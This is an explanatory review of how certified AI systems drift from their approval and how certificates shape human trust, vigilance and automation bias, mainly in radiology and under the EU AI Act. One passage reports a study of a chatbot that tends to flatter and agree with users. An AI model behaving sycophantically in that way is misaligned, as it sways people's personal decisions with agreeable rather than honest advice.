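# Keeping certified AI systems under scrutiny: user complacency, monitoring, recertification and incident reporting

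## What a certificate covers and how an approved AI system stops matching it

Certification of an AI system is a formal finding that the system meets stated requirements. A regulator, an independent body or the company that built the system may make that finding. The law generally requires it before medical devices and road vehicles are sold, so it rests on evidence from before sale. The software and the places where people use it change afterwards. Research on what happens after approval draws on law, software engineering and the psychology of automation. Much of it concerns whether anyone is still checking the system two or three years later, and who would notice if it got worse.

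In a hypothetical example, a company (the provider) sells a hospital (the deployer) software that analyses adult chest X-rays and flags those that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. The software also drafts a few sentences of the written report, using a language model that the provider rents from another company. The certificate covers version 2.0 for sorting adult X-rays by urgency, based on X-rays that a few hospitals took between 2022 and 2024. If the version, the use or the type of X-ray changes, the tool may work as well as before, but nobody has shown that it does.

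The approved use can be narrow. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, compared the European and American authorizations of three chest X-ray algorithms. Annalise.ai's product had European approval to detect 124 findings and American clearance for 5. Lunit's had 10 in Europe and 2 in America, and Qure.ai's had 15 and 1. A European radiologist using Lunit's product gets a heat map over the suspicious region, while an American radiologist gets only a mark that the film is positive. Makers choose what to claim with each regulator's rules in mind.

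The test data matter as much. Radiology approvals rest mostly on retrospective data, which are old scans with known answers, and Hillis and colleagues point out that such data cannot cover every situation in which a device will be used. Suppose the imaginary tool catches 95% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 95% of healthy films. If one test film in ten showed a collapsed lung, then among 1,000 films the tool raised 95 correct flags and 45 false ones, so about two flags in three were right. In the hospital, only one film in a hundred shows a collapsed lung. Among 10,000 films the tool raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about one flag in six is right. The software works as it did before and both accuracy figures on the certificate still hold, but a larger share of its flags are false because collapsed lungs are rarer in the hospital than in the test data.

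### Four forms of approval

| Form | Who judges | On what evidence | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance (US medical devices) | The regulator | The maker's file comparing the device with one already on sale | No fixed term |
| EU conformity assessment | An independent "notified body", or the maker itself, depending on the product | Technical documents, tests of the maker's claims, often an audit of its quality system | Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years |
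| European vehicle type approval | A national approval authority | Tests of sample vehicles and checks on production | No fixed term; it lapses for new vehicles when production ends or when newer rules rule the type out |
| US vehicle self-certification | The maker | The maker's own tests and analysis | No |

The 510(k) is one of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) routes to market, used for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble something already on sale. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the standard as comparative. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, called the predicate, whereas high-risk devices need an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) explains that the new device must have the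 same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or different technology that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker writes the submission, which averages over 1,000 pages, and an archived FDA page from 2009 says the agency does not inspect the factory before clearance.

A device approved by comparison with an earlier one can differ somewhat from the original. In February 2018 the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that detects blocked arteries in stroke patients, the first software of its kind. By July 2022 it had cleared another 30 devices in the same category through the 510(k) route. When the agency opened a related category for software that prioritises scans with suspected lesions, the first product in it also used the stroke detector as its predicate, the existing device it was compared with. That category does set a minimum score, requiring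 an area under the curve above 0.95. This measures the chance that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen diseased scan above a randomly chosen healthy one. Many categories have no minimum, and Hillis and colleagues found none in the EU's rules for medical devices, where assessors test a product against whatever its maker claims.

In Europe, medical devices are assessed by about 40 notified bodies, which are organisations designated by national governments. Approval by any one of them allows a device to be sold throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates under the Act last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk uses. The provider can renew them after a re-assessment, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them earlier. These time limits are the only fixed expiry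 dates in the table, and they do not cover every high-risk system. Outside regulated products, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. Providers of software for hiring or exam marking assess themselves, so they have no certificate that could expire.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator may check afterwards. For example, Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards, and began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists among its questions how far the certification depended on Tesla's own view that certain standards do not apply to such a car.

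### Four ways a system departs from its approval

The most obvious way a system stops matching its certificate is through a deliberate update. The provider retrains the X-ray tool on new films and releases version 2.1, which catches smaller collapses but also more often mistakes skin folds for them. Most approved radiology models are "frozen", meaning they change only when the provider releases a new version. A model that kept learning from each day's films would in effect be a new version every day. American and European rules differ on whether version 2.1 needs a new assessment.

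An unannounced change to a supplier's model is harder to see. The company that supplies the language model may replace it with a newer one under the same name. The X-ray tool would still show version 2.0 and raise the same flags, but its draft report might now read "no collapse" where it used to read "a small collapse cannot be excluded". The provider may find out from a release note or a radiologist's complaint. Regulators are at an early stage with products of this kind. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked the public in a discussion paper how it should evaluate medical devices built on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

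Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by a change in its inputs or surroundings rather than in its software. Hillis and colleagues give the example of a hospital that replaces its MRI scanners with stronger ones, after which an algorithm tuned to the old images does worse. In the imaginary hospital, a new X-ray detector with sharper contrast reduces the share of collapsed lungs the tool catches from 95% to 80%. One film in a hundred shows a collapse, so misses rise from one film in 2,000 to one in 500. A radiologist who reads fifty films a day used to encounter a miss about every eight weeks of work and now encounters one every two weeks, which is still rare enough to mistake for bad luck.

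A system can also stop matching its certificate when people use it outside the approved purpose. The emergency department is short of staff at night, and its doctors start sending patients home when the tool raises no flag, without waiting for the radiologist. The provider sold the tool for sorting a queue, where a radiologist still reads the film of a missed case, only later. The doctors now use it to rule out disease, so a patient whose disease it misses goes home before a radiologist has read the film. The software, the films and the error rate are the same as on the day of approval, and only the consequences of an error have changed. Hillis and colleagues list "detecting normal", in which nobody reads a film that the algorithm has passed, among the uses that people already propose for autonomous systems.

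After any of these changes, the evidence behind the certificate no longer describes the tool in use. The tool is not necessarily worse, and an update will often make it better. Different people are in a position to know about each change. The provider knows about version 2.1, and the supplier knows that it swapped the language model. The hospital's technicians know about the detector but have little reason to connect it with the software. The night doctors know what they have stopped waiting for, but may prefer not to mention it. A regulator learns of any of these changes only if somebody reports it or the regulator investigates.

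### What European law does not yet require

The AI Act does contain duties for the period after approval. For high-risk systems, most of them do not bind anybody yet.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable (banned), high, transparency (chatbots, for instance, whose users must be told they are talking to a machine) and minimal. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the one on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs outside assessment. The X-ray tool would be high-risk under Annex I. Cars are in a separate part of that annex, and the Act's requirements are to apply to them through vehicle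 law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the core rules for both groups. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027. The legislators postponed the rules because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

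Several of the postponed rules apply after approval. Providers will have to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Deployers will have to monitor the system in use, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 72 of the Act also obliges providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and Article 73 obliges them to report serious incidents. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing these two articles, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems. Because the rules that define "high-risk" are on hold, these duties seem to be on hold in practice too. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed rules when the political deal was reached. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish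 guidance on monitoring plans, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*.

Systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The four departures affect the exemption differently. A big enough update ends it, but a new X-ray detector or a new habit on the night shift does not, because neither changes the tool's design. The X-ray tool would still be supervised during the exemption, because the EU's medical device law already requires makers to follow up their products. In radiology, though, Hillis and colleagues found that mostly nobody had systematically assessed performance after approval.

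### The chain from approval to unnoticed failure

The concern is that approval raises trust, trust reduces checking, the system changes, and nobody notices. People often assert these steps together, but each is a separate empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. Users may ignore certificates, or they may report more trust on a questionnaire and check as often as before. The change may be harmless, or the provider may catch it even though no radiologist does. Checking may also decline simply because the tool keeps working, in which case it would decline just as much for an uncertified tool, and the certificate would not be the cause.

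Complacency here means checking an automated system less often than its real error rate and the consequences of its errors warrant. A radiologist is complacent if they stop looking properly at films the tool hasn't flagged, even though it misses enough problems to matter. Automation bias means following the system's wrong advice, as when a radiologist looks at a flagged film, sees a healthy lung and reports a collapse anyway because the tool flagged it. Lawyers use "automation bias" more broadly. Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as over-reliance on AI outputs. These definitions would cover both radiologists. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two problems need different remedies,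 and making radiologists look at more films doesn't help those who look and then defer to the tool.

Reasonable reliance on a good system is neither of these, and from the outside it can look just like complacency. A second look at a film is worth its cost when

*error rate × share of errors the look would catch × cost of an error > cost of looking*

Suppose a careful second look at an unflagged film takes four minutes and catches four misses in five, and the hospital would give 5,000 minutes of radiologists' time to avoid one missed collapse. At one miss in 2,000 films, the second look prevents harm worth two minutes on average but takes four, so a radiologist who skips it is behaving sensibly. A hospital that placed a high enough value on avoiding a missed collapse would reach a different answer. If a certificate gives accurate evidence that the error rate is low, we should want less checking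 after approval.

Now the hospital installs the new detector, and the miss rate rises to one in 500. A check still takes four minutes, but it now prevents, on average, harm equivalent to eight minutes of work. A radiologist who keeps skipping it has become complacent by definition, even though they work exactly as before. Researchers who only count how often people check therefore cannot distinguish complacency from good sense. They also need the tool's current error rate, and the certificate gives only the rate from before approval.

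## How a certificate changes users' trust and vigilance

Since 2023, several teams have tested how a certificate affects users by showing it to some people and not to others, mostly online and with members of the public. Most found that people trust a certified system more, at least before they have used it, but some found no effect. Far fewer measured whether people also look for errors less often when a system is certified.

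### The bacteria experiment

Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to this question and presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They asked 644 people online to work with an AI system that identifies bacterial infestation, and varied whether the system was certified and whether it was reliable. The averages here come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI. Before using the system, people rated their trust at 3.53 if it had a certificate and 3.19 if it did not. Their vigilance, or readiness to look for errors, averaged 3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without.

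The summary reports these averages as a 10.7% rise in trust and a 5.2% fall in vigilance. These percentages are a poor guide because they depend on the number at which the rating scale starts. If the lowest possible answer was 1 and the researchers had numbered it 0 instead, the same trust ratings would be 2.53 and 2.19, and the rise would be about 16%. Comparing the gap between the averages with the spread of people's answers is more useful, but OwnYourAI doesn't report that spread or the length of the scales. In *Explained or Certified?* (2025), an earlier experiment by Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues that shares two authors with OwnYourAI, trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the spread was similar here, a random person with a certified system would report more trust than a random person with an uncertified one about 63% of the time, and less vigilance about 58% of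 the time. Both figures would be 50% if the certificate had no effect. The shifts are therefore probably real but modest.

They are also first impressions, formed before anyone had seen the system at work. People had nothing to check yet, so "vigilance" was measured by what they said about themselves.

Once people had used the system, its reliability became the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. This is evidence against the strong version of the complacency argument, that a certificate keeps users less vigilant whatever they see. It is weaker evidence about systems whose errors are hard to see, because people in this experiment must have noticed at least some errors to be disappointed by the unreliable systems.

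That disappointment was greater when the system had a certificate. Psychologists call the gap between what people expected and what they got an expectation violation. The certificate had raised expectations, so a poor certified system fell further short of them than an equally poor uncertified one, and people who felt more let down trusted the system less. The researchers could choose who saw a certificate but not who felt let down, so the link between disappointment and distrust is a correlation. If it is causal, a visible failure makes users of a certified system more wary rather than complacent. That wariness could go too far, and a radiologist who stops believing the X-ray tool after a week of errors may go on ignoring it after the provider has fixed the fault. Nor does a failure make users more wary if nobody notices it, and these unnoticed misses matter most.

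The certificate also helped people follow correct advice from an unreliable system. OwnYourAI calls this measure "relative AI reliance". Researchers usually take the cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the system's was right, and calculate how often the person switched to the system's answer. Someone who switches in 15 of 20 such cases scores 75%. A higher score is a benefit because people who have seen a system fail often reject its good advice along with the bad.

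OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also requires people to reject wrong advice, and the measure leaves those cases out. A person who accepted every answer without looking would score 100%. The summary does not include the figure that bears most directly on complacency, which is how often people accepted the system's mistakes with and without a certificate. The result could therefore mean that the certificate made people use the system more intelligently, or that it made them more inclined to agree with it.

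### Why the studies disagree about trust

A Swiss survey had already found a rise in trust. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people to pick one AI system with low stakes, such as a music recommender, and one with high stakes, such as a tool for medical diagnosis or hiring. People rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, then rated both systems again as if they carried it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without reading about a label, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

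The content of that label is a bigger worry than the size of the rise. The label is a real one, the Swiss Digital Initiative's "Digital Trust Label", and its 35 criteria concern security, data protection, reliability (such as keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. It gives no accuracy figures, and in separate interviews with 12 people, some warned that this could lead to "blind trust". Some extra trust is reasonable, since many of the interviewees' worries about AI were about their data. But a label showing that a company encrypts its files is no evidence that its diagnoses are right, and a user who treats it as such will check them less without good reason.

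*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw a label with people who did not, in three studies of 128, 232 and 846 participants. The first two used a fictional hiring tool called MyJob. The largest, with participants selected to match the British population, added a fictional music recommender. The label raised both trust and the intention to use the system in all three studies. In the largest, people rated the labelled system's competence at 5.06 out of 7 on average, against 4.27 without a label, and the effect was about as strong for music as for job applications. The exact size of the effect deserves little weight, though, because the same simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points in the first study and by 2.06 in the second, although the team had recruited people in the same way.

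Neither the Swiss survey nor the MyJob studies can show complacency. Participants mostly imagined a decision being made about them, and a job applicant who trusts MyJob has nothing to check. A fictional tool also has no real error rate, so the extra trust might have been too much or still too little.

Other experiments found no general effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found that seals generally left trust unchanged, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Szymczyk and colleagues tested a seal on a breakfast recommendation tool with 436 participants. Trust averaged 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 without, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, *Explained or Certified?*. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people an automated investment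 adviser had a certificate from a reliable agency had almost no effect on their trust.

Who issued the label probably explains part of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told people that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. The breakfast seal was new and had no reputation. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought a system was. If that holds for vehicles, American carmakers' self-certification does little to make drivers complacent, and any overconfidence they have comes from other causes.

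Familiarity with a label may also affect how much users trust it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that one group of researchers first found that labels had no effect on trust in online shops, then years later found them highly effective. People may have learned what the labels meant in the meantime. If the same happens with AI certificates, today's experiments with invented seals underestimate the effect of an established one.

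The timing of the seal also fits the pattern. Participants in the breakfast study used the tool before they saw the seal, and the bacteria experiment suggests that a certificate adds little once people have their own experience of a system. But timing cannot explain the investment study, in which people had no experience of the adviser when they first rated it. Tausch and colleagues mention another possibility, that a seal may add nothing once people trust the system enough. The Swiss results fit this idea, since the label helped most where trust was lowest. But the label in the British study worked equally well at high and low stakes, so no single explanation covers all the studies.

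### How attitude and behaviour can part

Even a reliable finding about users' trust would not establish whether they check a system's output, because trust is only one influence on checking. A radiologist who trusts an X-ray tool completely may still read every film carefully because the hospital requires it. Another who distrusts the tool may follow it anyway at four in the morning, because a careful reading takes four minutes and the queue is long.

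Tausch and colleagues looked for such a split by asking about money as well as trust. They told 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and were deciding how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had an automated adviser with no quality assurance, another had the certified one, a third had a "formally verified" one, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input. It could show, for example, that the adviser always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a cautious customer, but not that the portfolio will make money.

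Stated trust barely differed between the groups, yet people seemed to give the verified adviser more to invest. This result is weak, partly because the abstract gives median investments of €65,000 and €50,000 out of a stake of only €10,000, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The abstract also reports the difference as descriptive, meaning that the medians differed, not that a statistical test confirmed an effect of verification. News of whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust much more than any form of quality assurance did, as reliability had in the bacteria experiment.

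There is better evidence for the opposite split, in which attitudes change but behaviour hardly does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some first saw an explicit warning about this tendency. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people. Such a small change in trust was unlikely to produce a large change in behaviour. The warnings also did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot, and that feeling may be what made its advice persuasive.

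A label that merely presented a system as AI had a similar effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes (2026)* used a test of Fitts' law, which predicts how quickly people can hit a target from its size and distance. The label raised expectations but did not change people's measured performance or how demanding or usable they found the system.

The bacteria experiment showed the opposite pattern. After people had used the system, the certificate had no direct effect on the trust or vigilance they reported, but it still changed how often they followed correct advice. A questionnaire at the end would have missed this remaining effect if it had been the only measure.

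Scharowski and colleagues defend the use of imagined scenarios by citing earlier work which proposed that people behave in them much as they do in real life. This is plausible for the decision to start using a product, which people make once and can picture in advance, but less plausible for checking its output. Few people can predict how carefully they will look at their four-hundredth X-ray of the week, so researchers studying complacency need to record whether people opened the image, how long they looked at it and whether they caught the error.

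### The case for certificates

Certificates exist because buyers mostly cannot judge quality themselves. For example, a hospital may be choosing between two X-ray tools, one worth €100,000 to it and the other €40,000. If it cannot tell them apart and thinks either is equally likely to be the better one, it will pay at most €70,000. If the better tool costs its maker €80,000 to supply, the maker cannot sell it without a loss, and only the worse tool stays on the market. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. A certificate solves it if the maker of the better tool can get one for less than €20,000 and the maker of the worse tool cannot get one.

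The second condition is hard to meet when assessors judge a product against its maker's own claims, as they do for medical devices in the EU. Both tools might then be certified. Certification would still exclude a product that fails to do what its maker promises, but it would not help the hospital choose between an excellent tool and a mediocre one with modest claims.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly (2024)* describes an experiment in which people read game show transcripts and tried to identify who was lying, with advice from an AI. People who relied on a poor adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done alone, but their performance recovered once the researchers told them how effective it was. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew it was good. Information about quality therefore mattered most when the adviser was poor, so withholding certificates from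 bad systems may be more useful than awarding them to good ones. However, participants learned the adviser's actual effectiveness, which is more information than a pass-or-fail certificate provides.

Companies that published their own accuracy figures would have a strong incentive to choose the test data and measure that made their systems look best. This is the main argument for independent certifiers, and users seem to agree. The Swiss interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, which summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports the same preference in both groups.

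On this view, a certificate is meant to raise trust, and the rise becomes a problem only when trust exceeds what the evidence supports. The same test applies when trust in unlabelled systems falls. In the largest study by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had a labelled system to compare with trusted the competence of an unlabelled one about 0.3 points less on the seven-point scale, and were less willing to use it. That caution is useful if the unlabelled system failed an assessment, but if its maker is still waiting for one or could not afford it, users may be avoiding a good system.

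### From an online session to months of work

Very little of this evidence concerns people who use certified systems at work. The online studies probably exaggerate a certificate's effect on these users in some respects. A lay person judging an image of bacteria has little else to go on, whereas a radiologist can form an opinion from the X-ray itself. Knowledge may also make people more sceptical of certificates in general, since the lay users in the interviews viewed certification more positively than the AI experts did. In an experiment, the certificate is new and prominent, but a radiologist may never have seen the one for the X-ray tool if the purchasing department filed it years ago. Where the law requires approval before sale, every tool on the ward has it, so approval doesn't make any one tool stand out.

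In other respects the studies may understate the effect. Participants in an online experiment only have to look at images, whereas clinicians also have a queue of patients and may have colleagues who have stopped double-checking. The experiments also put no patient at risk if a participant misses something. This could make the studies either understate or overstate the effect, because a professional has stronger reasons both to check and to find a certificate reassuring.

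The biggest difference is how often errors occur. A short experiment needs a system that fails often enough for participants to see errors. If a system gets one image in four wrong, only about 6% of people will see ten images in a row without an error, so nearly everyone quickly finds out that it is unreliable. Once the hospital has installed its new detector, the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung in one film in 500, up from one in 2,000. A radiologist who reads fifty films a day then has a 61% chance of getting through a five-day week without encountering a miss, the same as the chance of getting through four such weeks at the old rate. Telling the two rates apart would take months of carefully reading even the films the tool had not flagged. In the bacteria experiment, users' own experience outweighed the certificate within a single session. When errors are as rare as the X-ray tool's,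 the first impression a certificate gives could last far longer, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

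## Why people check less as a system keeps working

A radiologist who is new to the X-ray tool will probably read the unflagged films with care. The radiologist will almost never find anything, because the tool misses a collapsed lung in only one film in 2,000. Other work is waiting, so the radiologist gradually spends less time on unflagged films, even if the tool has no certificate. A quicker reading is less likely to catch a miss, so misses seem even rarer than they are.

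### Experiments on monitoring automation

The classic evidence comes from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer by hand and manage fuel for four half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those in the variable group.

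When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Reliable automation made them inattentive only when they also had other work to do, and a radiologist with a queue of patients always has other work.

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey built on this work in a 2010 review, which treated complacency and most automation bias as problems of attention that depend on the person, the situation and the machine. Two later experiments looked more closely at what people do when they check. In the larger one, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could verify the diagnosis by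 calling up readings on the screen. Half of them encountered a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making a final mistake, and some students accepted it:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one early failure made the students less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis. Of those who had seen one, 4.5% accepted it, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, the students who had seen a failure also called up more of the readings they needed (97.4%, compared with 92.0%).

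How long the aid had worked without failing made no significant difference to how much students checked, which does not fit the usual account that each success reduces checking a little further. Their trust did fit that account, rising while the aid worked, dropping sharply after a failure and taking about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen an early failure kept verifying almost everything even after they trusted the aid again. The sessions lasted two hours at most, and Manzey and colleagues note that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years.

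Checking did decline in their other experiment, with 56 students, but most of the decline looks more like saving effort than carelessness. Over time the students stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, while still calling up more than 90% of the essential ones. They skipped necessary checks mainly on the most complex faults, where verifying the diagnosis meant intervening in the system as well as looking at it.

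More worryingly, some students checked and still got it wrong. Eleven of the 88 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not called up all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A hospital that logged only whether its radiologists opened each film would count radiologists who did this as careful.

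### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model shows how a sensible user can end up not checking a system that has become unsafe. The user checks an output when

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the error rate the user believes the system has, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. This is the earlier rule for a second look at a film, except that the user's belief takes the place of the true error rate, which the user doesn't know.

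Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches half of all errors, an error costs 500 and a check costs 3. A user should then check only if they believe that more than 1.2% of outputs are wrong. If they believe that 2% are wrong, they should expect a check to save 5 on average, which is more than it costs, but at 1% the expected saving is only 2.5.

A short run of luck is enough to lower a user's estimate of the error rate from 2% to below 1.2%, where they stop checking. Suppose they hold the 2% estimate about as firmly as if they had seen one error in 50 outputs. After 34 checks that find nothing, their estimate falls to one in 84, just under 1.2%. But their checks catch only half the errors. If the true rate is 2%, each check has a 1% chance of finding one, so 34 checks in a row will find nothing 71% of the time. Most such users would therefore stop checking while the error rate still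 justified it. A user who allowed for missed errors would need about 70 checks that found nothing to reach the same estimate, and that would still happen about half the time.

Now an update raises the true error rate to 4%. A check would save 10 on average and still cost 3. Over the next 1,000 outputs the system makes 40 errors, and a user who checked everything would catch about 20 of them. A user who has stopped checking catches none, so the system looks as good to them as before the update. Their belief can change only if an error is discovered some other way, for example when a patient returns to the emergency department two days later. Even then, the news may reach a different doctor.

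In this model, a certificate has most of its effect at the start. If it lowers a new user's belief from 2% to 1%, the user never starts checking. They then don't get the experience that outweighed the certificate in the bacteria experiment, unless the errors are noticeable without checking.

Real users don't do these sums, but experiments suggest that each quantity matters:

- **The believed error rate** depends on more than the record. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a classifier that labelled 14 images and made at most one mistake, always a false alarm. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, so people can draw different conclusions from equally accurate systems.
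- **The cost of checking** pushes people towards accepting the system's answer. Manzey and colleagues' students skimped on the faults that were hardest to verify, and a review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that users defer more as outputs become harder to corroborate.
- **The chance of catching an error** falls when people look without paying attention. That makes each check worth less, which is another reason to skip it.
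- **The loss** often falls on somebody else. If the user feels only 100 of the 500, checking becomes worthwhile for them at a believed error rate of 6%, and they would not check even if they knew about the update.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Most of the evidence on AI comes from radiology, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced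 radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Those gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap is the help that good suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was also simulated. A hospital would not keep using a tool for long if it was wrong on 12 films in 40.

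A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 included unaided readings and used a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed a set of mammograms alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. With the AI, the median share they caught of the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. The share they correctly cleared of the healthy mammograms it wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%. For these ten readers, the AI's misses were therefore more dangerous than its false alarms, which is a problem for anyone relying on a radiologist to catch what the X-ray tool leaves unflagged.

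The readers also searched the images slightly less thoroughly with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers, compared with 0.47 without the AI, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer without taking it in, like the students with the nitrogen flow, or noticed something and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The test set also contained many AI errors, as the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

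Experience seems to help, though the studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, but the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were much less steady.

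People sometimes follow a wrong AI output even after judging the case correctly themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and then recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed their recommendation to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. They needed a reason to stand by their own reading, which checking more often would not have given them.

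Alberdi (2009) warned against calling all such errors complacency, arguing that they may come from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty and that they vary with the case, the person's skill and the design of the computer aid. For example, a radiologist who half-sees a shadow that the tool hasn't flagged has some reason to dismiss it, knowing that the tool is usually right about shadows.

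Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, but limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors saw patients with help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used PreA, and did little better than chance. They concluded that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. That is a fair reading, but if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who copied it might write much the same notes as doctors who reached their own conclusions. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

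These studies are good evidence that people defer to AI, but much weaker evidence that they defer more over time, because none of them followed the same clinicians for months while a tool kept working.

### Other users, and drivers over several weeks

Some people say they would stop checking a system's work after only brief use. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built an AI system for reviewing research literature that would not proceed until the user had approved each stage. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. They might act differently in practice, but they can hardly have based their answers on a long record of good work. Users can also easily click through a compulsory approval step without checking the work.

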